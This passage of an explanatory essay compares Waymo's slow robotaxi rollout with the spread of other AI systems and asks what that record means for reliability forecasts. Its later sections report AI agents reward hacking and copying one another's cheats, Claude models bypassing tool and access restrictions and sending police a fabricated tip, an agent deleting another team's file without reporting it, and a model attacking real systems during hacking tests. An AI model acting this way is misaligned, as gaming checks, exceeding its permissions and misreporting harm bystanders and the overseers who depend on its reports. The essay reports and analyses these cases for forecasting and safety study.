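| Texas | 2017 | Austin, March 2025 | Over 7 years |
| Georgia | 2017 | Atlanta, June 2025 | About 8 years |
| Nevada | 2017 | Las Vegas, by November 2026 | About 9 years |
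| Florida | 2019 | Miami, January 2026 | Over 6 years |

Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco before any of these cities, even though it needed approval from two agencies there. If a lack of permission had been holding Waymo back, it would have gone to Texas first. It preferred a difficult city close to its engineers, with many potential riders.

Lenient rules do affect where companies go once they are ready. Kothari notes that most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida. Tesla (2026) reports that it opened in three Florida cities in July. In the Bay Area, the company was still using human drivers in October 2025.

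### California, measured in days

The California Public Utilities Commission, whose approval follows the DMV's, keeps dated records that can be used to measure the delay in California.

| Area | DMV approval to Waymo's filing | Filing to CPUC approval | CPUC approval to public opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Not listed | 241 days | 10 months |
| Los Angeles and the Peninsula | 8 days | 42 days | 8 months in Los Angeles |
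| San José and more of the Peninsula | 9 days | 54 days | Not listed |
| San Diego, Sacramento and much of the state | 68 days | 198 days | 18 days in San Diego |

The CPUC gave Waymo permission in San Francisco and Los Angeles many months before Waymo dropped its waiting lists there, so people on those lists were not waiting for the CPUC. Local opposition did not slow Waymo much either. In 2024 the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion six weeks after the company filed, despite protests from the Los Angeles transportation department, San Mateo County, the city of South San Francisco, San Francisco's transportation authority and San Francisco's taxi workers (CPUC 2024).

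The last expansion took much longer, 266 days from the DMV's approval to the CPUC's. Waymo took 68 days to file. The CPUC's staff then took 93 days to ask for more information, including about children riding alone and how Waymo protects riders during a major disruption. Waymo answered in two weeks, and the approval came 91 days later. The San Francisco power cut happened a month before Waymo filed, so some of the regulatory delay probably stemmed from a failure in Waymo's own operations.

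Faster CPUC approval would probably not have changed the San Diego opening date much, though the CPUC might have delayed Waymo there, since San Diego is the only place where the approval came just before the opening. Denver and Tampa, which the CPUC doesn't regulate, kept to the same schedule, and Waymo still had human supervisors to remove in all three cities in early July, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*.

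California riders had to wait for the CPUC to approve Waymo's Ojai van on August 14, but Waymo did not open it to the public in Phoenix until that month either, even though Arizona has no such approval process. Waymo also had permission for Sacramento in August, but *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company was still validating its technology there.

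The delay mattered more around San Francisco Bay, where Waymo already had cars it could have sent to new suburbs. But even if the approval caused all of September's rebound in California's rides, that rebound was 69,000 rides a week, at most a fifth of the amount by which Waymo will miss its target of a million a week.

### Where the law does stop the cars

In a few places the law is a barrier. At the start of 2026, New York State still required a person at the controls, and Washington, D.C., had no rules allowing a company to carry passengers without one. Waymo had named Washington as one of its cities for 2026, but better software could not have removed the legal barrier there.

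Federal vehicle rules can also hold a company back. Zoox designed a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, which doesn't meet standards written for cars with drivers. NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate the vehicle in August 2025, but the company could only give free rides until it received a commercial exemption on July 30, 2026, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). It started charging in Las Vegas the following month. The exemption covers 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, fewer in total than Waymo expects to add in 2027.

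Waymo avoided this problem by fitting its equipment to ordinary cars with steering wheels. Tesla instead certified for itself that the Cybercab meets the standards. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had done so, with answers due on October 30, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results. Of the three companies, Zoox has the best claim that regulators held it back, and they cost it about a year of revenue.

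In Germany, too, legal permission came before Waymo was ready to operate. The country has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021, but when Waymo announced a German launch in August 2026, it was only about to start mapping streets there, with specialists at the wheel (AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026)).

### What it cost

Waymo raised about $3 billion from investors in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026. Alphabet supplied much of this money and all of Waymo's funding before 2020. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's losses separately, but its "Other Bets" group, in which Waymo is the largest business, lost about $4.4 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 loss included a one-time charge of about $2.1 billion for Waymo employees' stock.

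Fares cover only a small part of that. At an assumed $20 a ride, 500,000 to 650,000 rides a week would bring in $520 million to $680 million a year. A company with less money could not have sustained such losses for long, which helps explain why so many rivals quit.

Cost doesn't explain Waymo's own early delay well, though, because Alphabet could have bought the cars but had no software that could safely drive them all. Google's first lidars cost about $75,000 each, and Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut the price by 90 percent by building its own. In 2021 John Krafcik said that a complete robotaxi cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, at most about $180,000. At that price, the 20,000 Jaguars of the 2018 plan would have cost up to $3.6 billion, and Alphabet's profit in 2018 was about $31 billion.

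Apple's exit is further evidence that money was not enough. Apple was richer than any of the other companies, but it worked on a car for about a decade without carrying a passenger.

Cost probably matters more now that the software works. A Waymo in California gives about 24 rides a day, which at $20 each comes to $175,000 a year. That has to cover the car, charging, cleaning, insurance and staff. Waymo has 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but staffing those positions around the clock takes about 300 people, or one for every ten cars. That count excludes roadside crews, cleaners and depot workers. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers for every car. If Waymo needed as many and each cost $60,000 a year, they would use up about half of the car's fares.

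The Ojai is meant to lower these costs, but it has had little effect so far. Waymo had about 300 in service in August 2026 (ChinaTechNews, *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities*, 2026), roughly one in 13 of its cars. Expensive cars may well have kept Waymo's fleet small after 2022, but they can't explain why the first public ride without a driver came in 2020 rather than 2018.

### Was Waymo too cautious?

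If Waymo's cars prevent most injuries, each year of delay meant more people were hurt by human drivers. RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good* applies the same reasoning to driverless cars in general. It compares releasing them when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Early release saved more lives in most of its scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over decades.

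A rough estimate for Waymo is much smaller. If it had put 20,000 cars on the road by 2022, as planned, and each had driven 170 miles a day, they would have covered 1.24 billion miles a year. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 14 deaths over that distance. If the robotaxis prevented four fifths of them, the delay has led to about 11 deaths a year, or around 50 by now. The effect on injuries would have been larger, since by Waymo's own benchmark the cars would have prevented about 3,800 injury crashes a year.

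Those figures assume that Waymo's 2022 software was as good as its 2026 software and that each robotaxi mile replaced a mile in an ordinary car. RAND's much larger numbers also assume that one company's earlier launch would have brought forward driverless cars nationwide, which a few thousand taxis in dense cities might not have done.

Some evidence suggests that Waymo could have grown faster. By 2023 its safety advantage over human drivers, measured by injuries, was already about as large as it is today. A company launching at the earliest safe moment would have started with a much narrower margin. But Waymo knew the margin only after its cars had driven millions of miles, and the average hid specific faults. A fleet of twenty thousand cars with the 2025 school bus defect would have passed perhaps six times as many stopped buses before the repair as Waymo's actual fleet did.

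Cruise's crash did little to set back the industry in California, although people who defend the slow approach often argue that one company's crash can do so. The DMV approved Waymo for Los Angeles 79 days after it suspended Cruise, and the CPUC's review that followed was its fastest for Waymo. The DMV had suspended Cruise 22 days after the collision. A company that could lose its permits that quickly has a business reason to expand slowly, even if faster growth would prevent injuries on average.

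## What the record implies for forecasts about other AI systems

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from the project that later became Waymo. He recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the technology was very close. Driverless rides did not open to everyone in nearby San Francisco until 2024.

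Some forecasters expect other AI systems to follow Waymo's path, from an impressive demonstration through years of repairs to a limited service. Others think cars are an unusually hard case. Which view fits a given system depends largely on what happens after it makes a mistake.

### From demonstration to daily use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI in general to spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did. In their newsletter of the same name, they argue that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to any effect on society, and that the benefits and risks arrive only when people deploy the system. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

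Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does consistently the "capability-reliability gap". Waymo's trouble with school buses is a fair example, since Urmson could show the software handling a bus in 2015 and the cars were still driving past some stopped buses ten years later. In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor announced a paper that tries to measure the gap in AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks on their own.

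Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a reply to the essay, argues that the rollout was slow partly because driving software needed field trials. Each version learned from data that the previous one gathered on the road. The blog's example is a parking lot where idle Waymos gathered at night and honked at one another, disturbing the neighbors, a problem few engineers would have thought to simulate.

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that many other fields will need the same kind of practice, which is probably the weakest part of the comparison. An agent that writes software can run its program in a private copy of the real environment, see it fail and try again thousands of times a day without involving customers, but a system that negotiates leases or manages a hospital ward has no such copy. Because software agents can improve before they are deployed, a forecaster has to ask field by field where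 the practice will come from.

Another critic, oliviahelens, accepts both the reliability gap and the slow spread of AI in safety-critical work in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, but says the essay still understates AI's impact. Both positions can be right, since taxis and hospitals may change slowly while much other work changes fast.

### What another nine costs

Karpathy attributes the long wait to what he calls the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has reached the first nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has reached the second, and so on. He says that "every single nine is the same amount of work".

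| Success rate | Failures per million tasks | Someone who assigns 20 tasks a day sees a failure | A job of 100 steps finishes without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | Every 5 days | 37% of the time |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | Every 50 days | 90% of the time |
| 99.99% | 100 | Every 500 days | 99% of the time |

Raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent means removing nine tenths of the failures, and reaching 99.99 percent means removing nine tenths of the rest.

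Each tenfold cut in a system's failure rate can take as much work as the last if the remaining failures come from rarer and rarer causes. Suppose a system succeeds at 99 percent of tasks and fails in 90 kinds of situation that each turn up once in 10,000 tasks, 90 more that each turn up once in 100,000, and so on, with each group ten times rarer than the one before. Repairing the first 90 raises its success rate to 99.9 percent, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. Repairing the next 90 raises it to 99.99 percent, a gain of 0.09 points.

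They also have to find the faults before they can fix them. They would need about 10,000 tasks to encounter each fault in the first group once, and 100,000 for each in the second. Each additional nine of reliability therefore takes the same amount of work only if the fleet or the simulator grows tenfold with every step. For a company with a fixed number of test cars, Karpathy's rule is somewhat optimistic.

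It is too gloomy when one change repairs many kinds of failure together, as a larger or better-trained model can. If every month of work removes the same share of whatever failures are left, the failure rate after *t* months is

*p* = *p*₀ × e^(−*kt*)

and each nine takes ln 10 / *k* months, or about 3.3 times as long as it takes to halve the failures. Karpathy thinks that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. That would mean halving its failures every six to nine months, which is quick, and the company still did not have a driverless service when he left.

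Waymo's number of nines also depends heavily on which failure is counted. In California, about 98 percent of rides go without a long stop for remote help, which is not yet two nines. At the insurance institute's rate, a police-reportable crash happens about once in 184,000 average rides, which is more than five nines. Human drivers would have one about every 58,000 trips, which is more than four. Waymo's crash rate in that study is 68 percent lower than human drivers', a difference of about half a nine.

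Most of the improvement in reliability came before the cars were as safe as human drivers, when outsiders could see very little of it. Since then, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers has stayed at about four fifths, while the company has expanded to more than a dozen new cities, made its cars drive more assertively and started using freeways. A forecaster who watched only the safety figures would have seen no progress during the years when the service grew fastest.

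### Work that can be redone

The case against using cars as a guide to other AI systems is that a car can't retry a left turn, must decide within a fraction of a second, and may hit a stranger who never agreed to the risk. Much office and research work allows time to find mistakes and fix them before they harm anyone. If a draft contract contains an error, a colleague sends it back, and fixing it takes an afternoon.

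Retries are valuable because they can add nines of reliability quickly. Suppose an agent gets a task right nine times in ten, and a perfect check catches every failure and sends it back. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds within three attempts 1 − 0.1³ of the time, or 99.9 percent. That adds two nines in a few minutes of computing, a gain that took Tesla years.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, raised other objections with Karpathy. A car's software has to be small enough to respond at once, while a model doing office work can be large and slow. Adding a robotaxi also means paying for a whole car, while adding a copy of a model means paying only for the computing it uses. Karpathy accepted both points and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything in the physical world.

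Karpathy was less sure about Patel's claim that today's models already have the perception and common sense that driving engineers spent years building. If Patel is right, putting a model to work in a new profession is like taking a finished robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that the models still had many gaps, and that nobody knew how much of that ability they already had.

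Progress over the following year supported Patel's view, at least in software. Karpathy said in the interview that coding agents still felt to him like elementary school students. By late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people were using AI. A 2025 forecast of coding agents' progress based on Waymo's eleven-year path to a public service would have been badly wrong.

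Karpathy's better argument is that mistakes in some software work can do serious harm. A weekend project can crash without harming anyone, but a security hole in a live system can expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. Patel's point about speed supports this argument. He put the human error rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years of driving. Seven years of full-time office work is about 14,000 hours, and a thousand agents running day and night would do that much work in 14 hours. At an error rate that would be excellent for one employee, they would make a serious mistake more than once a day.

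Retries also protect only as well as the check does. If the check passes one bad result in twenty, the share of bad results among those accepted settles at

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.55 percent

however many times the agent tries again. The user has a little over two nines and can buy no more of them with computing. To get a third, somebody has to improve the check, which may be slow human work of the kind that Waymo's engineers know well.

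AI agents' errors may not be independent of each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated.

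Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw the cheat went on to cheat themselves. This complicates the retry argument, because agents that share their failed attempts also share examples of how to cheat. Agents can fail together because they run the same software, as Waymo's cars do, and they can also copy bad behavior from each other.

### Agents on the live internet

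An AI agent that acts on real websites lacks much of the protection against mistakes that office work provides. Once it has sent an email, bought a ticket or submitted a public form, other people are involved, and the action may be impossible to undo. This makes it more like a robotaxi than a coding assistant is.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples involving its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world effect was minimal.

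On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model wrote on a police tip form that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

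Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to a company passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Waymo's engineers had the same difficulty, because a list of dangers contains only those that somebody thought of, and their library of emergencies lacked a quarter of the conflicts that their test cars then met.

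The workarounds resemble the freeway closures. In both cases, the software treated a barrier someone had put up as an obstacle to its goal. Anthropic also responded much as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring catches such behavior. Both companies made their systems safer immediately by limiting where those systems could operate, but gave up the best source of evidence about whether a repair works.

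The two cases differ in how soon the operator found out. After the April flood, Waymo restricted its fleet the same day. Anthropic disclosed the false tip on October 9, twelve weeks after the model sent it, and the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A company can't fix a failure it hasn't noticed, and outsiders can't include that failure in their counts.

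### Tests that tempt

The most precise figures on how agents misbehave come from tests designed to provoke misbehavior. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark that measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 percent, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one failure in which an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

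It would be a mistake to read 8.0 percent as the chance that the agent cheats on a customer's next task. The rate in ordinary use is a sum over every kind of situation,

field rate = Σ (how often users meet situation *i*) × (how often the agent cheats in it)

and a benchmark measures only the second factor, in situations that its designers picked because cheating was possible. If one real task in 200 offers a comparable temptation, the agent with the 8.0 percent score would cheat on about one task in 2,500. If one in five does, it would cheat on about one in 60. Nobody has published the first factor. The same gap kept Waymo from converting its scores on staged emergencies into a crash rate.

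An average can also hide where the failures are. An agent that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 8 percent, and so would one that cheated in about one of every 12 runs in every scenario. The first would be quite safe for anyone who could avoid those two scenarios, much as Waymo's cars are safer away from roadworks.

Researchers have good reasons to plant shortcuts in their tests. Finding a cheat usually takes human readers or another AI model, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to a well-known set of coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes detection reliable, but only because every task now contains a planted shortcut.

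Anthropic's reports on models that attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises show how much the rate of a problem can vary with the setting.

| Where the incidents occurred | Incidents | Runs or transcripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government hacking test of Claude Mythos 5, with live internet and safeguards off | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's hacking tests in which the model may have reached the internet | 3 | About 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
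| Anthropic's wide scan, covering many kinds of test and training | 4 | About 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The top row is from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the others are from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The rows cover slightly different things: the top row covers any action beyond the test's scope that affected real people or organizations, while the other two cover break-ins. Even so, a journalist could report the rate of this kind of behavior as one run in five or one in 120 million, and cite Anthropic correctly for either.

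Dividing by all 481 million transcripts makes the rate look too low, because most of them showed no sign of internet access, so the model could not have attacked anyone. If only the 9.2 million that Anthropic's automated search flagged for closer review are counted, the rate would be one in 2.3 million. None of these figures covers customers' use, where Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely because customers are not ordering the model to carry out a cyberattack. But Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 still attacked when its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation.

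Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user complaints about agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 1,468 negligible. The complaints come from real use rather than staged tests, but they are unverified, and no one can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks the users had assigned. Robotaxi researchers would have the same problem if they had the federal crash reports without Waymo's mileage.

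Test scores are still useful for comparing models, since a model that cheats 20 times as often in the same 25 scenarios is probably the worse choice for an unsupervised job. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the stronger claim that such cheating is a warning about high-stakes work. In Vaid's experiment, agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, against 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. This gives some support for part of Cawley's claim, because the cheating carried over from task to task, but the experiment did not raise the stakes.

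### Carrying a record to a new place

Insurers have to decide what a robotaxi company's record in one city is worth in another, and their methods put numbers on a question that forecasters usually settle by feel. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used 648 Waymo crashes of all severities from June 2025 to April 2026. The traditional method blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

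estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate, where *Z* = miles / (miles + *K*)

The weight *Z* ranges from 0, for a city with no useful record, to 1, for a city whose own record is all an insurer needs. *K* is larger when crash rates fluctuate more within each city and smaller when underlying crash rates differ more between cities.

| City | Crashes | Miles | Own rate per million miles | Weight on own rate | Blended estimate |
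|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles. Waymo drove fewer miles than that in Phoenix during the period, so an insurer using this method would give more weight to the average of all four cities than to Phoenix's own crashes. After the first million miles in a new city, that city's own crashes would get a weight of under 2 percent.

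However, forecasting one city's crashes from the rate in other cities can be badly wrong. The three cities other than Phoenix together had 7.4 crashes per million miles. Applying that rate to Phoenix would have predicted about 345 crashes there, but 134 happened. The same method predicts 38 crashes for Austin, which had 74.

Some of this difference between cities probably comes from how Jang estimated mileage. Jang had no mileage by city for those months, and so split the total according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. That gives too many miles to Phoenix, where Waymo has driven longest, and too few to Austin, where it started recently. Comparing the insurance institute's mileage through 2024 with Waymo's a year later suggests that Phoenix had about 33 percent of the miles in 2025, not 40, and Austin about 8 percent, not 6. With those shares, Austin's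 rate is about 2.2 times Phoenix's instead of 3.5. That is still a large difference for one company running nearly the same software in both cities.

Jang then tried to improve the forecasts by measuring how similar cities are. A small neural network compared their streets, intersections, population and past crashes, and the forecast for a new city gave more weight to the cities most like it. For Denver, which is most like Austin and Phoenix, the 95 percent range was 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles. For Miami it was 0.045 to 11.3, a 250-fold difference. The middle estimates, between 0.7 and 1.2 for each new city, are hard to believe because they are far below the rate of every city in the table. The width of the ranges is more informative, because it shows how little an insurer knows about the crash rate in a new city before the cars have driven there.

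Jang's method may not do better than a simpler one that treats all cities as alike. Four cities are too few to tell, and Jang calculates that a test would need about twelve, with some 40 crashes each. At the average crash rate, 40 crashes would take about seven million miles. Waymo now operates in enough cities but has not yet driven enough miles in most of them.

Jang acknowledges that the comparison of streets may also miss dangers specific to driverless cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles, because it relies on data about roads and human crashes. Those dangers took Waymo off the freeways. In the fall of 2025, a forecaster could have compared Phoenix's freeways with its surface streets on everything in the human crash data and still had no warning about construction cones.

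Reliability is harder to forecast for other AI systems because there is no agreed unit, like the mile, for measuring how much work an agent has done or how different a new job is from its old ones. If an agent does a year of accounting at one company without errors, that is some evidence that it will do the same work well at another company, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle a stranger's inbox.

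### Questions for a forecaster

Someone predicting how quickly an AI system will spread, or how well it will behave once it does, could start with these.

- Can anyone check the work and redo it before it affects other people? A reviewer can return a faulty program to the agent that wrote it, but the Philadelphia police already had the tip.
- What does the success rate count as a failure? Waymo's cars have less than two nines for finishing a ride without a long stop, and more than five for avoiding a police-reportable crash.
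- Who chose the situations, and what is the denominator? Gray Swan picked its 25 scenarios, and the users who post complaints pick theirs.
- If one copy fails, will the others? Seven Waymos drove into Bay Area roadworks on the same day. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, against 2 percent of the rest.
- Where will the system get practice on rare cases? Waymo needed public roads for the honking in the parking lot, while a coding agent can rehearse on a copy.
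- How different is the next place from the ones on record? Jang's range for Miami is a good corrective for anyone tempted to answer with a single number.
- How soon would the operator learn of a failure, and could it withdraw the system without stranding the people who rely on it? Waymo left the freeways within a week, and its riders still had city streets.
- Does the forecast give a date, a quantity and a list of places? Waymo's leaders missed on all three, and by most on quantity. Karpathy says self-driving will be finished when people no longer need a driver's license, which is the test that Urmson set for his son in 2015.
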